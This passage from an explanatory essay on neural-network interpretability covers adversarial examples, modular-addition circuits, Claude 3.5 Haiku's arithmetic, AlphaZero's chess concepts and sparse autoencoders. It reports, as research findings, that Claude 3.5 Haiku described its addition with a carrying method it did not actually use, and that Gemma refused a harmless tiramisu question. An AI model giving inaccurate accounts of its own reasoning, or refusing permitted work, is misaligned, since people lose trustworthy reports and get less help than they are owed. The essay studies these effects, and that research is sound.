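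The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature also allows a mixture of a robust feature, such as the shape of the ears, and fragile noise that predicts nothing, as Goh pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but said that such mixtures could not explain their result. The attack would reverse only the noise, so the new classifier would learn to connect dogs' ears with "frog" and would fail on ordinary photographs.

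### Artefacts and the Doppler shift

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argued that even if the patterns do predict labels, some may be artefacts rather than properties that the animals have but people cannot see. An artefact is a systematic pattern that arises from the interaction between the world and whatever measures or processes it, such as a lens flare in a photograph.

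Artefacts can mislead people who don't know where they come from. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes because the train's motion squeezes the sound waves in front of it and stretches those behind. A listener who doesn't know this might conclude that the horn itself has changed. Now that people understand this effect, called the Doppler shift, weather forecasters use it to measure the speed of approaching storms. Buckner thinks we should neither discard a classifier's strange patterns nor trust them until we know their origin.

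Whether an artefact does harm can depend on the purpose. If an engineer adds up smooth waves to approximate a signal with a sudden jump, the sum overshoots next to the jump, however many waves she adds. In a heartbeat recording, the overshoot could help her find when the jump happens, but it could lead to a serious error if she needed the voltage to set a pacemaker.

Buckner allows that some of the strange patterns may be real properties of animals that human eyes miss, rather than artefacts. For comparison, many animals have four types of colour receptor where most people have three, so a bird may see a vivid patch on a mate's plumage that looks dull to us, even though the extra colour is a real property of the feathers.

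To tell the two apart, he suggests analysing the same data with several methods. A pattern that appears with all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one. In a relevant later experiment, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that learn from unlabelled photographs by matching altered copies of the same photograph, filling in hidden patches, or removing noise.

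Li and colleagues used another procedure from Ilyas and colleagues rather than the relabelled photographs. It starts with an unrelated photograph and changes it until a classifier's last hidden layer responds as it does to, say, a dog. The result carries mostly non-robust features of dogs if the classifier is ordinary, and mostly robust ones if it was trained to resist attacks. Li and colleagues trained networks on each set with all four methods, and divided their accuracy by what the same method achieved with ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.79 for the robust features and 0.31 for the non-robust ones, which worked well only when the network learned from labels. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different designs trained on labels, but poorly between learning methods.

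Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, not real features. By Buckner's test, this makes them more likely to be artefacts. Classifiers trained on labels may still use them, however. A faint pattern that only helps predict the word "dog" is useful to a classifier, but a network trained to fill in hidden patches may not learn it. On the permissive definition, the pattern would still be a feature of the classifier.

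### Imperceptible or impossible to understand?

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but brittleness does not by itself make a feature incomprehensible. Nobody could see the faint checkerboard in the invented example, yet two sentences were enough to describe it, and a computer could make it visible by increasing the contrast. Engstrom and colleagues discuss a real case from Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, whose networks learned to classify photographs using only their high-frequency component, the part of an image that changes most rapidly from pixel to pixel. This component can look meaningless to people, but engineers can describe it exactly with mathematics.

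People may also have some sense of what the classifiers respond to. Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial images and asked which label a computer would choose. Participants did much better than chance on most of the images, though many of these came from attacks that make visible changes.

Even when people can easily see a pattern, they may not understand why it changes a network's output. Sharif and colleagues made glasses with brightly patterned frames, and when a female researcher wore them, a face recognition network identified her as Sharif, a man, 88 per cent of the time.

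The relabelling experiment therefore shows that a pattern can be useful to a classifier without people noticing it. People might still be able to understand the pattern after studying it. To rule that out, researchers would first have to identify the pattern, and the experiment only establishes that one exists.

### Many small nudges

Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that attackers exploit the overlap between features in superposition. If they are right, the patterns may be less alien than they look. Suppose the direction for "frog" overlaps with 50 unrelated directions by 0.1 each. An attacker who raises each of those 50 features by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to "frog", even though each change is small. The total change would look like noise to a person, because the 50 features have nothing in common except their overlap with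 "frog".

If this is right, looking for a single strange property behind the attack is much the same mistake as looking for what cats and cars have in common. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment worked because the small changes contain overlapping combinations of useful features, but they did not test this directly.

Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial examples. In small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units, more superposition generally made the network easier to attack, and training it to resist attacks reduced the superposition. They then used sparse autoencoders to study versions of ResNet18, an image classifier. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, as expected if those versions had less superposition. In the last stage of the network, ordinary photographs activated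 about 126 of the autoencoder's features on average, and photographs altered by a strong attack activated about 351. But nobody can directly change the amount of superposition in a real classifier, so Gorton and Lewis cannot say how much of a classifier's vulnerability to attack superposition explains. They write that researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples.

Researchers also have not found a reliable way to make classifiers resistant to attacks. One method trains a student network to imitate a teacher network that already resists them. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, report that a more resistant teacher often fails to improve its student and sometimes makes it worse. This suggests that classifiers are still fragile in 2026, but not that faint, predictive patterns are the cause. Nakkiran's black and white images show that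 a network can be just as fragile without such patterns. ResNet18 is also small and old by current standards, so we don't know how far today's large vision models depend on these patterns. Repeating the relabelling experiment with those models would test this directly.

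## Networks that do arithmetic: features understood only through mathematics

The relabelling experiment showed that image classifiers use faint patterns, but it could not identify them. In small networks that do arithmetic, researchers have been able to write formulas for features that nobody uses when adding numbers, and have confirmed that the networks depend on these features.

In the best-known case, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It had one attention layer, which moves information between positions in the input, followed by a layer of 512 ReLU units, which processes the information at each position. Its task was modular addition, in which the count starts again from zero at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Given two numbers from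 0 to 112, the network had to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. The network could not have memorised answers it had never seen, so it must have learned some general procedure.

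### Numbers as angles

The procedure is easiest to follow on a twelve-hour clock, where 7 + 8 = 3.

1. **Turn the numbers into angles.** Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, which fix a point on a circle. These are (−0.87, −0.5) for 7 and (−0.5, −0.87) for 8.
2. **Add the angles.** The sum is 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90. To get there from cosines and sines, one needs two identities from school trigonometry: cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. They give 0 and 1, the cosine and sine of 90 degrees.
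3. **Score every possible answer.** The score is the cosine of the difference between the candidate's angle and the sum's. The number 3, at 90 degrees, scores 1. Its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.
4. **Repeat with other waves and add the scores.** Suppose each hour also counts as 150 degrees. The number 3 scores 1 again, but 2 and 4 now score −0.87. In total, 3 gets 2 points, its neighbours get 0, and no other candidate gets more than 1.

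The last step matters more with 113 numbers, because on a single wave the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network used five waves. On one of them, each number is about 45 degrees further round the circle than the one before.

### Removing the waves

Nanda and colleagues found the waves with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. The weights that encode the input numbers could have contained 56 frequencies, but only six were strong, and the later layers used five of those. The weights from the 512 units to the outputs lay almost entirely along ten directions in activation space, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, the predicted cosine or sine of the sum accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in the units' activity.

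They then removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss sharply, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70 per cent. Removing the ten directions from the units' activity raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than guessing, since giving all 113 answers the same probability would produce a loss of about 4.73. The later weights and these removals show which patterns the network uses, unlike the evidence in Smolensky's coffee example.

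The individual units would have been hard to interpret without the formula. Most of them follow a single frequency. On the twelve-hour clock with 150 degrees to the hour, a unit that followed the cosine through a ReLU would be active for 0, 2, 5, 7 and 10. These numbers have something in common, though one would not notice it while adding. If we number the twelve notes of the musical scale from C, they are C, D, F, G and B flat, which are neighbours on the circle of fifths. To someone who had not noticed this, the list would look like the kind of disjunction that made Shea distrust the reading of single units.

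### The step that nobody had explained

Step 2 requires multiplication, but ReLU units don't multiply. Nanda and colleagues checked that the layer produced the right products for every input, but did not explain how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) objected that the layer was still a black box.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described a procedure that avoids multiplying the inputs. They called it the Pizza and the earlier procedure the Clock. They found the Pizza in a network trained on addition modulo 59 whose attention weights were fixed, so attention could only average the two inputs.

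The Pizza algorithm uses the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. For 7 and 8, this midpoint lies in the direction of 225 degrees. For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3 on the clock, it lies in the opposite direction, at 45 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. Doubling the angle of either end of this line gives 90 degrees, the position of 3, because 450 degrees and 90 degrees are the same place on the clock.

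The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers opposite on one are not opposite on another. It got 32.8 per cent of sums right with only one circle left in place, and 91.4 per cent with three. On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. A network with ordinary attention did not have the same weakness with opposite numbers, and Zhong and colleagues took it to be a Clock. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

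Yip and colleagues worked out how ReLU units double an angle. Each unit receives a wave and passes on only the positive half, which contains a new wave at twice the frequency. The units' waves are shifted by evenly spaced amounts, and the output weights make the original waves cancel and the doubled-frequency waves add up. This is mathematically the same as estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per unit. They used this description to prove limits on the layer's error without running the layer on every pair of numbers, and they found the same pattern in 150 other networks.

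### One procedure or several?

If networks trained on the same sums learn unrelated procedures, understanding one network helps little with understanding the next. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, remainders alone are sometimes enough to identify a number. For example, 7 + 8 = 15 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with the same remainders is 3.

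A prime number such as 59 has no smaller divisors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks instead rely on looser groups of numbers that are close together on one of the circles, such as 0, 2, 5, 7 and 10 in the musical example. Each frequency favours one group of answers, and the right answer is the one they all favour. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which matched the researchers' counts in trained networks.

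In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reexamined the networks that Zhong and colleagues published. In the supposed Clock network, the inputs to the ReLU units formed a filled disc, as in the Pizza network, whereas adding angles would have produced a circle. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, they concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

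If they are right, step 2 describes what the layer achieves rather than how. The removal experiments by Nanda and colleagues remain valid, because they tested which waves the network uses. Researchers broadly agree that such networks represent the inputs and their sum as waves, but disagree about the steps in between.

Later work has filled in some of those steps. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the result as a majority vote, in which each unit's frequency and shift bias its output, and the biases cancel over many units. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU units with randomly chosen shifts are enough if there are many of them. But nobody has explained why some designs learn a few frequencies and others learn all of them. McCracken and colleagues ask whether the networks have learned something "that both we, and prior work, fail to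 see".

Multiplication gives a clearer example of people misreading a network. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly all frequencies, which suggested a much less interpretable procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to the use of the wrong Fourier transform. The usual transform takes the numbers in counting order, but multiplication is simpler when they are ordered as powers of a single number, because multiplying powers only requires adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁷. Powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3⁷ equals 3, which is the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. Logarithm tables rely on the same method. With the numbers in this order, the network's weights contain only a few frequencies, and the network multiplies by adding exponents.

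### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's 2024 model, computes a sum. They replaced part of the model with a more readable substitute built from 30 million learned components, then tracked how those components affected one another.

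"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits and works like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

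The component for 6 and 9 was also active in texts without a plus sign. In a list of references, it helped the model predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the component represents the addition of last digits, whatever the text is about.

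When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. But the researchers found the same two paths as before and no sign of carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process.

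Other studies have found different mechanisms. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that circles as it rises, and add them with the Clock procedure. A circle with ten steps of 36 degrees would be a natural way to handle last digits. On it, 6 and 9 become 216 and 324 degrees, which add up to a full turn plus 180 degrees, the angle for 5, the last digit of 15. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate groups of units for each digit of the answer, and changing one group changes only that digit. These findings may be compatible, but they come from different models and methods, and nobody has combined them into one account.

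### Looking for the carried 1

Lindsey and colleagues say their method captures only a small part of what the model does, so it could have missed a carry. Other researchers have looked for one directly. If a model represents the carry in 36 + 59, switching the carry off should change the answer from 95 to 85.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a test of whether a Llama model represents the carry in addition. The researchers copied activations from one sum into another, where only one of the two had a carry, and at first the answers changed as predicted. But in these pairs the tens digit of the answer always changed along with the carry, so they had probably copied the digit rather than the carry. When they used pairs in which the carry and the tens digit varied independently, the test was a "total failure".

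In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested versions of the language model Olmo-3-7B from successive stages of its training. Probes could read the carry from the activations, but altering the activations rarely produced the predicted answer. One method did so in 1.6 per cent of 64 test cases for the earliest version and 12.5 per cent for the final one, and another never did. Dalton notes that the interventions may have targeted the wrong places. If they did not, the carry may be like the parts of speech in BERT, which a probe can read but the model hardly uses.

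The school method describes the model better when it writes out its working. Dalton blocked the model from using the written steps that dealt with carries, and in the final version this changed its later predictions more than blocking random steps did. So "I carried the 1" may be accurate when the model writes out a sum but false when it does the sum in a single step.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains its answer through a separate computation, which may not use whatever produced the answer. Transcripts alone can't show whether it does, because a model might use the real cause without mentioning it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) asks whether training could make such explanations accurate. Until training can do that, anyone who wants to know a model's features has to look inside the model.

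### Unfamiliar to people who add, familiar to mathematicians

The small network uses cosines, which everyday explanations of addition don't mention, but people can understand its features after study. Anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow the network's procedure and predict what will happen if a wave is removed. The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are easier to understand, since "ends in 5" and "near 92" are plain English. Only the way the model combines them differs from what children learn at school.

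These successes may not be typical. Nearly all the complete accounts come from small networks trained on a single algorithmic task, where researchers know the right answer for every input and can often test every one. Even so, Nanda and colleagues relied on a lot of manual work, which they doubted would carry over to larger models without automation. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their examples from those.

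Mathematicians had also worked out Fourier analysis and modular arithmetic long before anyone trained these networks. The multiplication networks looked uninterpretable until someone applied the right transform. If a network relied on mathematics that nobody had yet developed, its features would look just as disordered, and researchers would have no easy way to tell whether people could ever understand them.

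## AlphaZero's chess concepts: can people learn a machine's features?

Researchers could recognise the waves in the addition networks because mathematicians already had a theory of them. Chess lets researchers study networks that may have gone beyond human knowledge, because some programs play far better than any person and strong players can try to learn from them. The best-studied of these programs is AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. A search procedure then uses the network to explore possible continuations.

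AlphaZero is also a harder test for Shea, who expected a network's features to have familiar contents partly because people give its outputs their meaning. The 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* raises a similar concern, that other networks may have learned human concepts only because they trained on human data. AlphaZero had only the rules of the game and the results of its own play, and nobody labelled its training positions with concepts such as "king safety".

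### Probing for concepts that chess players already have

In the published version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to look for known chess concepts in AlphaZero. A linear probe predicts a property of the position from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written measures of properties such as king safety and mobility. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves. For each layer, and at many stages of AlphaZero's training, they trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others.

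The probes predicted many of the concepts well, though not perfectly. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. Accuracy usually rose through the first ten of the network's 20 blocks of layers, then levelled off or fell. The same probes did much worse on the untrained network, so the improvement came from what AlphaZero had learned.

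McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's expected result from human concepts. After 128,000 training steps, the piece values that gave the best prediction were close to those beginners learn. Material, the total value of a player's pieces, mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, had not yet seen the other results when he compared games between versions of AlphaZero and saw a similar order.

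The researchers acknowledge that, as with BERT's parts of speech, AlphaZero may not use the information a probe can read from it. For example, a probe could read a Stockfish measure called "imbalance" from early layers but not from the last shared layer, and the measure contributed almost nothing to the predicted result. They also split each layer's activations into components without choosing concepts first, and could not explain most components in later layers.

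Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. They describe the deeper representations as "alien", but low accuracy on these concepts doesn't establish that. The deeper layers may have discarded "control of the centre" once earlier layers had used it to choose a move, and may instead represent the move itself, such as "move the knight", which people can understand.

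Probing for a list of human concepts can't reveal a concept that isn't on the list. *Playing Dumb* (2026), which used 172 concepts to study Maia-2, a network that imitates players of different strengths, has the same limitation. To find concepts that people lack, researchers needed a method that didn't start from human ones.

### Extracting a concept from two lines of play

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) developed such a method. They define a concept as "a unit of knowledge" and assume that AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction in activation space.

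They start with a position and take two lines of play from AlphaZero's search, the one it prefers and a worse one. They then look for a direction along which the preferred line scores higher at every step. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations in the two lines and *v* is the direction, they choose the *v* whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring signs, such that

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*.

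(The preferred line must win by some margin, since otherwise a *v* made entirely of zeros would do.)

For example, suppose a layer has two units. The preferred line produces (0.6, 0.2) and then (0.7, 0.3), while the worse line produces (0.1, 0.3) and then (0.2, 0.1). The first unit is higher in the preferred line both times, but the second is higher only once. The direction (1, 0) separates the lines using only one unit. The real layers had up to 16,384 units, and the researchers compared the preferred line with several worse ones that branched off at different points. They also reversed the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero's plan avoids.

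A direction found from one position might describe only that position. So the researchers searched for prototypes, which are other positions where the same direction separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. In one prototype, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and attack the black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank and regroups on the other side of the board, which takes longer but is the only way to keep an advantage.

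### Filters for teachability and novelty

Schut and colleagues used the teachability filter to test whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if the student learned more from its prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

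To make novel concepts more likely, they had started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then compared each remaining concept with AlphaZero's activations on its own games and on grandmasters' games. They counted a concept as novel if they could rebuild its direction more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the grandmasters' games. This test removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

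The novelty filter measures what people have played, so a plan they already understand could pass as novel if it is rare in human games. For example, a grandmaster might understand a plan but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

The teachability filter is a more serious limitation if we want to know whether people can understand AlphaZero's features in general. It kept only concepts that a close relative of AlphaZero could learn from examples, and these may also be easier for people to learn, so we can't use the study to estimate how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could not learn. We can't use the 97.6 per cent figure for this either, because many of the rejected directions may not have been concepts, and people might have been able to learn some of the others. The 2023 preprint concedes that teaching a network may differ from teaching people.

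### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested 13 concepts on four grandmasters, all of whom had held a world championship title. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts that the others did not see. First they solved about four puzzles per concept. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without names or explanations of the concepts. Finally they solved new puzzles drawn from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

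| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

(The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 percentage points. That fits 7 out of 16, the score implied by the preprint, better than 7 out of 15.)

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which the researchers call statistically significant. They report a standard error of 0.12, a measure of how much the average might vary by chance. This seems too small, because the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3 if the changes are in whole puzzles and add up to 11, with eight rises and two falls. The result is borderline on a cruder check. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least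 eight of ten changes would be rises about 5 per cent of the time.

The study also had no control group. When the researchers taught the student network, they compared training on the concept's prototypes with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because any lesson from a stronger player might help. They didn't make this comparison with the grandmasters, who may have learned something general about AlphaZero's style. The researchers say that studying the solutions may have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to this. They also list differences in puzzle difficulty and overthinking as possible influences, and present the study as a proof of concept.

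Later papers sometimes leave out this caution. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) cites the study for "machine-specific concepts transferable to humans". The study had only four players and 103 answers, so it supports the weaker claim that very strong players may find more of AlphaZero's moves after studying similar ones.

### Did they learn the same concept?

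Even if the improvement is real, the grandmasters may have learned something other than AlphaZero's concept. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to that square, which made a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move and later gave up a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from zero out of four puzzles to two out of four.

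Nobody has said exactly what these two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactical threats to improve the position of the pieces, but warn that their description may not capture it fully. A player could improve their score by using a cruder rule, such as "look for a quiet queen move before attacking". That rule would help with the second puzzle and with the earlier one in which the queen moves back to the first rank. A better test would include positions where a quiet queen move fits the rule but not AlphaZero's concept, and check whether the player can tell the difference.

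A grandmaster might also have learned the concept without being able to describe it, as with much ordinary chess skill. *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (2026) distinguishes extraction, in which people turn a machine's unstated knowledge into explicit statements, from assimilation, in which that knowledge changes their own unstated knowledge. The grandmasters studied examples, so any learning was probably closer to assimilation.

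The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a stricter standard in 1988. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that he called a learning system "ultra-strong" if it could communicate what it had learned in a form that measurably improved people's performance beyond what studying the data alone would achieve. The grandmasters had only the data, which were puzzles and their solutions. To meet Michie's standard, someone would have to state the concept and show that the statement improves players' performance more than studying the puzzles and solutions alone.

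Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tried to produce such statements automatically. They score an explanation of a chess move by how well the motif it describes generalises to new positions. Leading language models did poorly, often just describing what was on the board. A method that looks for properties present after one move but absent after the alternative nearly tripled their average score. This resembles Schut and colleagues' comparison of two lines of play, but the results are in English. A motif can predict good moves without being something the chess engine represents, so the score measures how useful an explanation is rather than how faithful it is to the engine.

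### New words for machine concepts

A short English description of an unnamed concept may make the concept sound more familiar than it is. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and argues that people should coin new words for such concepts. Chess players needed words like "fork" and "pin" to discuss each other's games efficiently, and may need new ones to discuss AlphaZero's games.

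A new word also discourages people from assuming that the machine's concept is the same as theirs. When researchers found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new label, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine".

Some units in a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model's activations seem to represent the first letter of a word. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that these units also respond to many words with the letter in second place, and that their content is closer to "this letter near the start". Someone who labelled such a unit "starts with B" would count its responses to words like "above" as errors. As with "continuant" in the speech network, whether a unit's content looks mixed depends on which concepts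 it is compared with.

One objection is that people can describe a new concept with existing words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but say that long descriptions are awkward to use and combine, as they would be if English had no word for "house". Their argument shows that new words are convenient, but it doesn't support the stronger claim in their title. Others expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close as models improve, but Hewitt and colleagues expect it to widen once machines surpass people.

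The researchers added three new words to Gemma, a Google language model, training only the list of numbers that stands for each word and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They used two of the words to teach the model human concepts. With one, Gemma followed requests for longer answers far more often. The other stood for variety, which they tested by asking the model to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69 per cent of the time. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7 and had only about a 20 per cent chance of finding the number within 100 tries. With the word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more.

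Only the third word was meant to teach people a machine concept. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a new word for "good" on the best and worst of them. Gemma gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt used the word to ask for "extremely good" ones, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not good" ones. Gemma sometimes refused the second request, even when the question was how to make tiramisu. Because Gemma judged its own answers and no human participants tried to learn the word, the experiment shows that a new word can steer a model, but not that it helps people understand one.

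In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain their new words in English. When they trained a word to produce one-sentence answers and asked a Gemma model for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking the model for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. The connection between the word and the behaviour is strange, though "short answer" is an ordinary concept.

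They also replaced the new words with the model's longer English explanations. Across seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, the new words moved the model's behaviour 92 per cent of the way to the target on average, and the explanations moved it 83 per cent. Existing words did nearly as well, but the researchers had chosen concepts that people already understand, so we can't tell from this whether English would do as well for a concept like AlphaZero's. Barez and colleagues say that researchers have still done little to identify concepts that matter to a model but don't match human categories.

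### Understandable to whom, and when?

Suppose a grandmaster learned one of AlphaZero's concepts from the puzzles. If a feature must be a property that people understand, the concept became a feature when the grandmaster learned it, although nothing in AlphaZero had changed. It would still not be a feature if the test were whether a beginner understands it. The human-concept definition therefore needs to specify who must understand a property, and by when.

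It also needs to specify what counts as understanding. If finding the right moves is enough, the grandmaster who went from zero to two correct out of four may have partly understood the concept. If understanding requires putting the concept into words, perhaps nobody understands it yet. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends testing whether people can use an explanation correctly, and notes that different scientists may need different explanations. A concept might therefore be understandable to one expert but not another only because the first had a better teacher.

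Learning a new concept can also change the concepts that people already have. *Concept frustration* (2026) describes machine concepts that contradict how people expect familiar concepts to relate to each other. In its experiments, adding such a concept to a model built on human concepts rearranged how the model represented the familiar ones. Similarly, a chess player who learns when AlphaZero gives up its queen for long-term gains may come to mean something slightly different by "advantage", which would change the list of features she already recognised.

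A defender of the human-concept definition could reply, as in the AlphaFold case, that "understandable" means learnable in principle, so the concept was a feature before anyone learned it. But then a failure to learn a concept could never show that it is not a feature. For example, the grandmasters did worse on two concepts after studying them, but a defender could say they needed more time, or a chance to play out the positions against AlphaZero, as Schut and colleagues suggest for future studies. On the permissive definition, these two concepts are features if AlphaZero represents and uses them, and researchers can study separately which people can learn them and how.

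## Language models: how many learned features have a human meaning?

Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero one at a time and tested 13 of them on people. Researchers who study language models use sparse autoencoders to split a layer's activity into thousands or millions of directions, and another language model to write an English label for each one. In principle, they could then count how many directions have a meaning that people understand, but the count depends heavily on how they built the autoencoder and how they checked the labels.

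### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes the activation pattern of one layer, *x*, and rebuilds it approximately from a dictionary of directions. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has units. The entries are vehicles, although researchers often call them features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the standard design:

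1. **Encode.** The autoencoder computes one number for each entry, *f* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁), where *W*₁ and *b*₁ are learned weights and biases and σ is a function such as the ReLU. Most of these numbers should be zero.
2. **Decode.** It multiplies each entry's direction by the entry's number and adds up the results. This gives the reconstruction *x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂, where the columns of *W*₂ are the directions.
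3. **Train.** Over many texts, training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the loss ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*).

The first part of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second part penalizes using many entries at once, and in the simplest version *S*(*f*) is the sum of the entries in *f*. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up for sparsity. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the few largest entries, and some add a third term to revive entries that have stopped activating.

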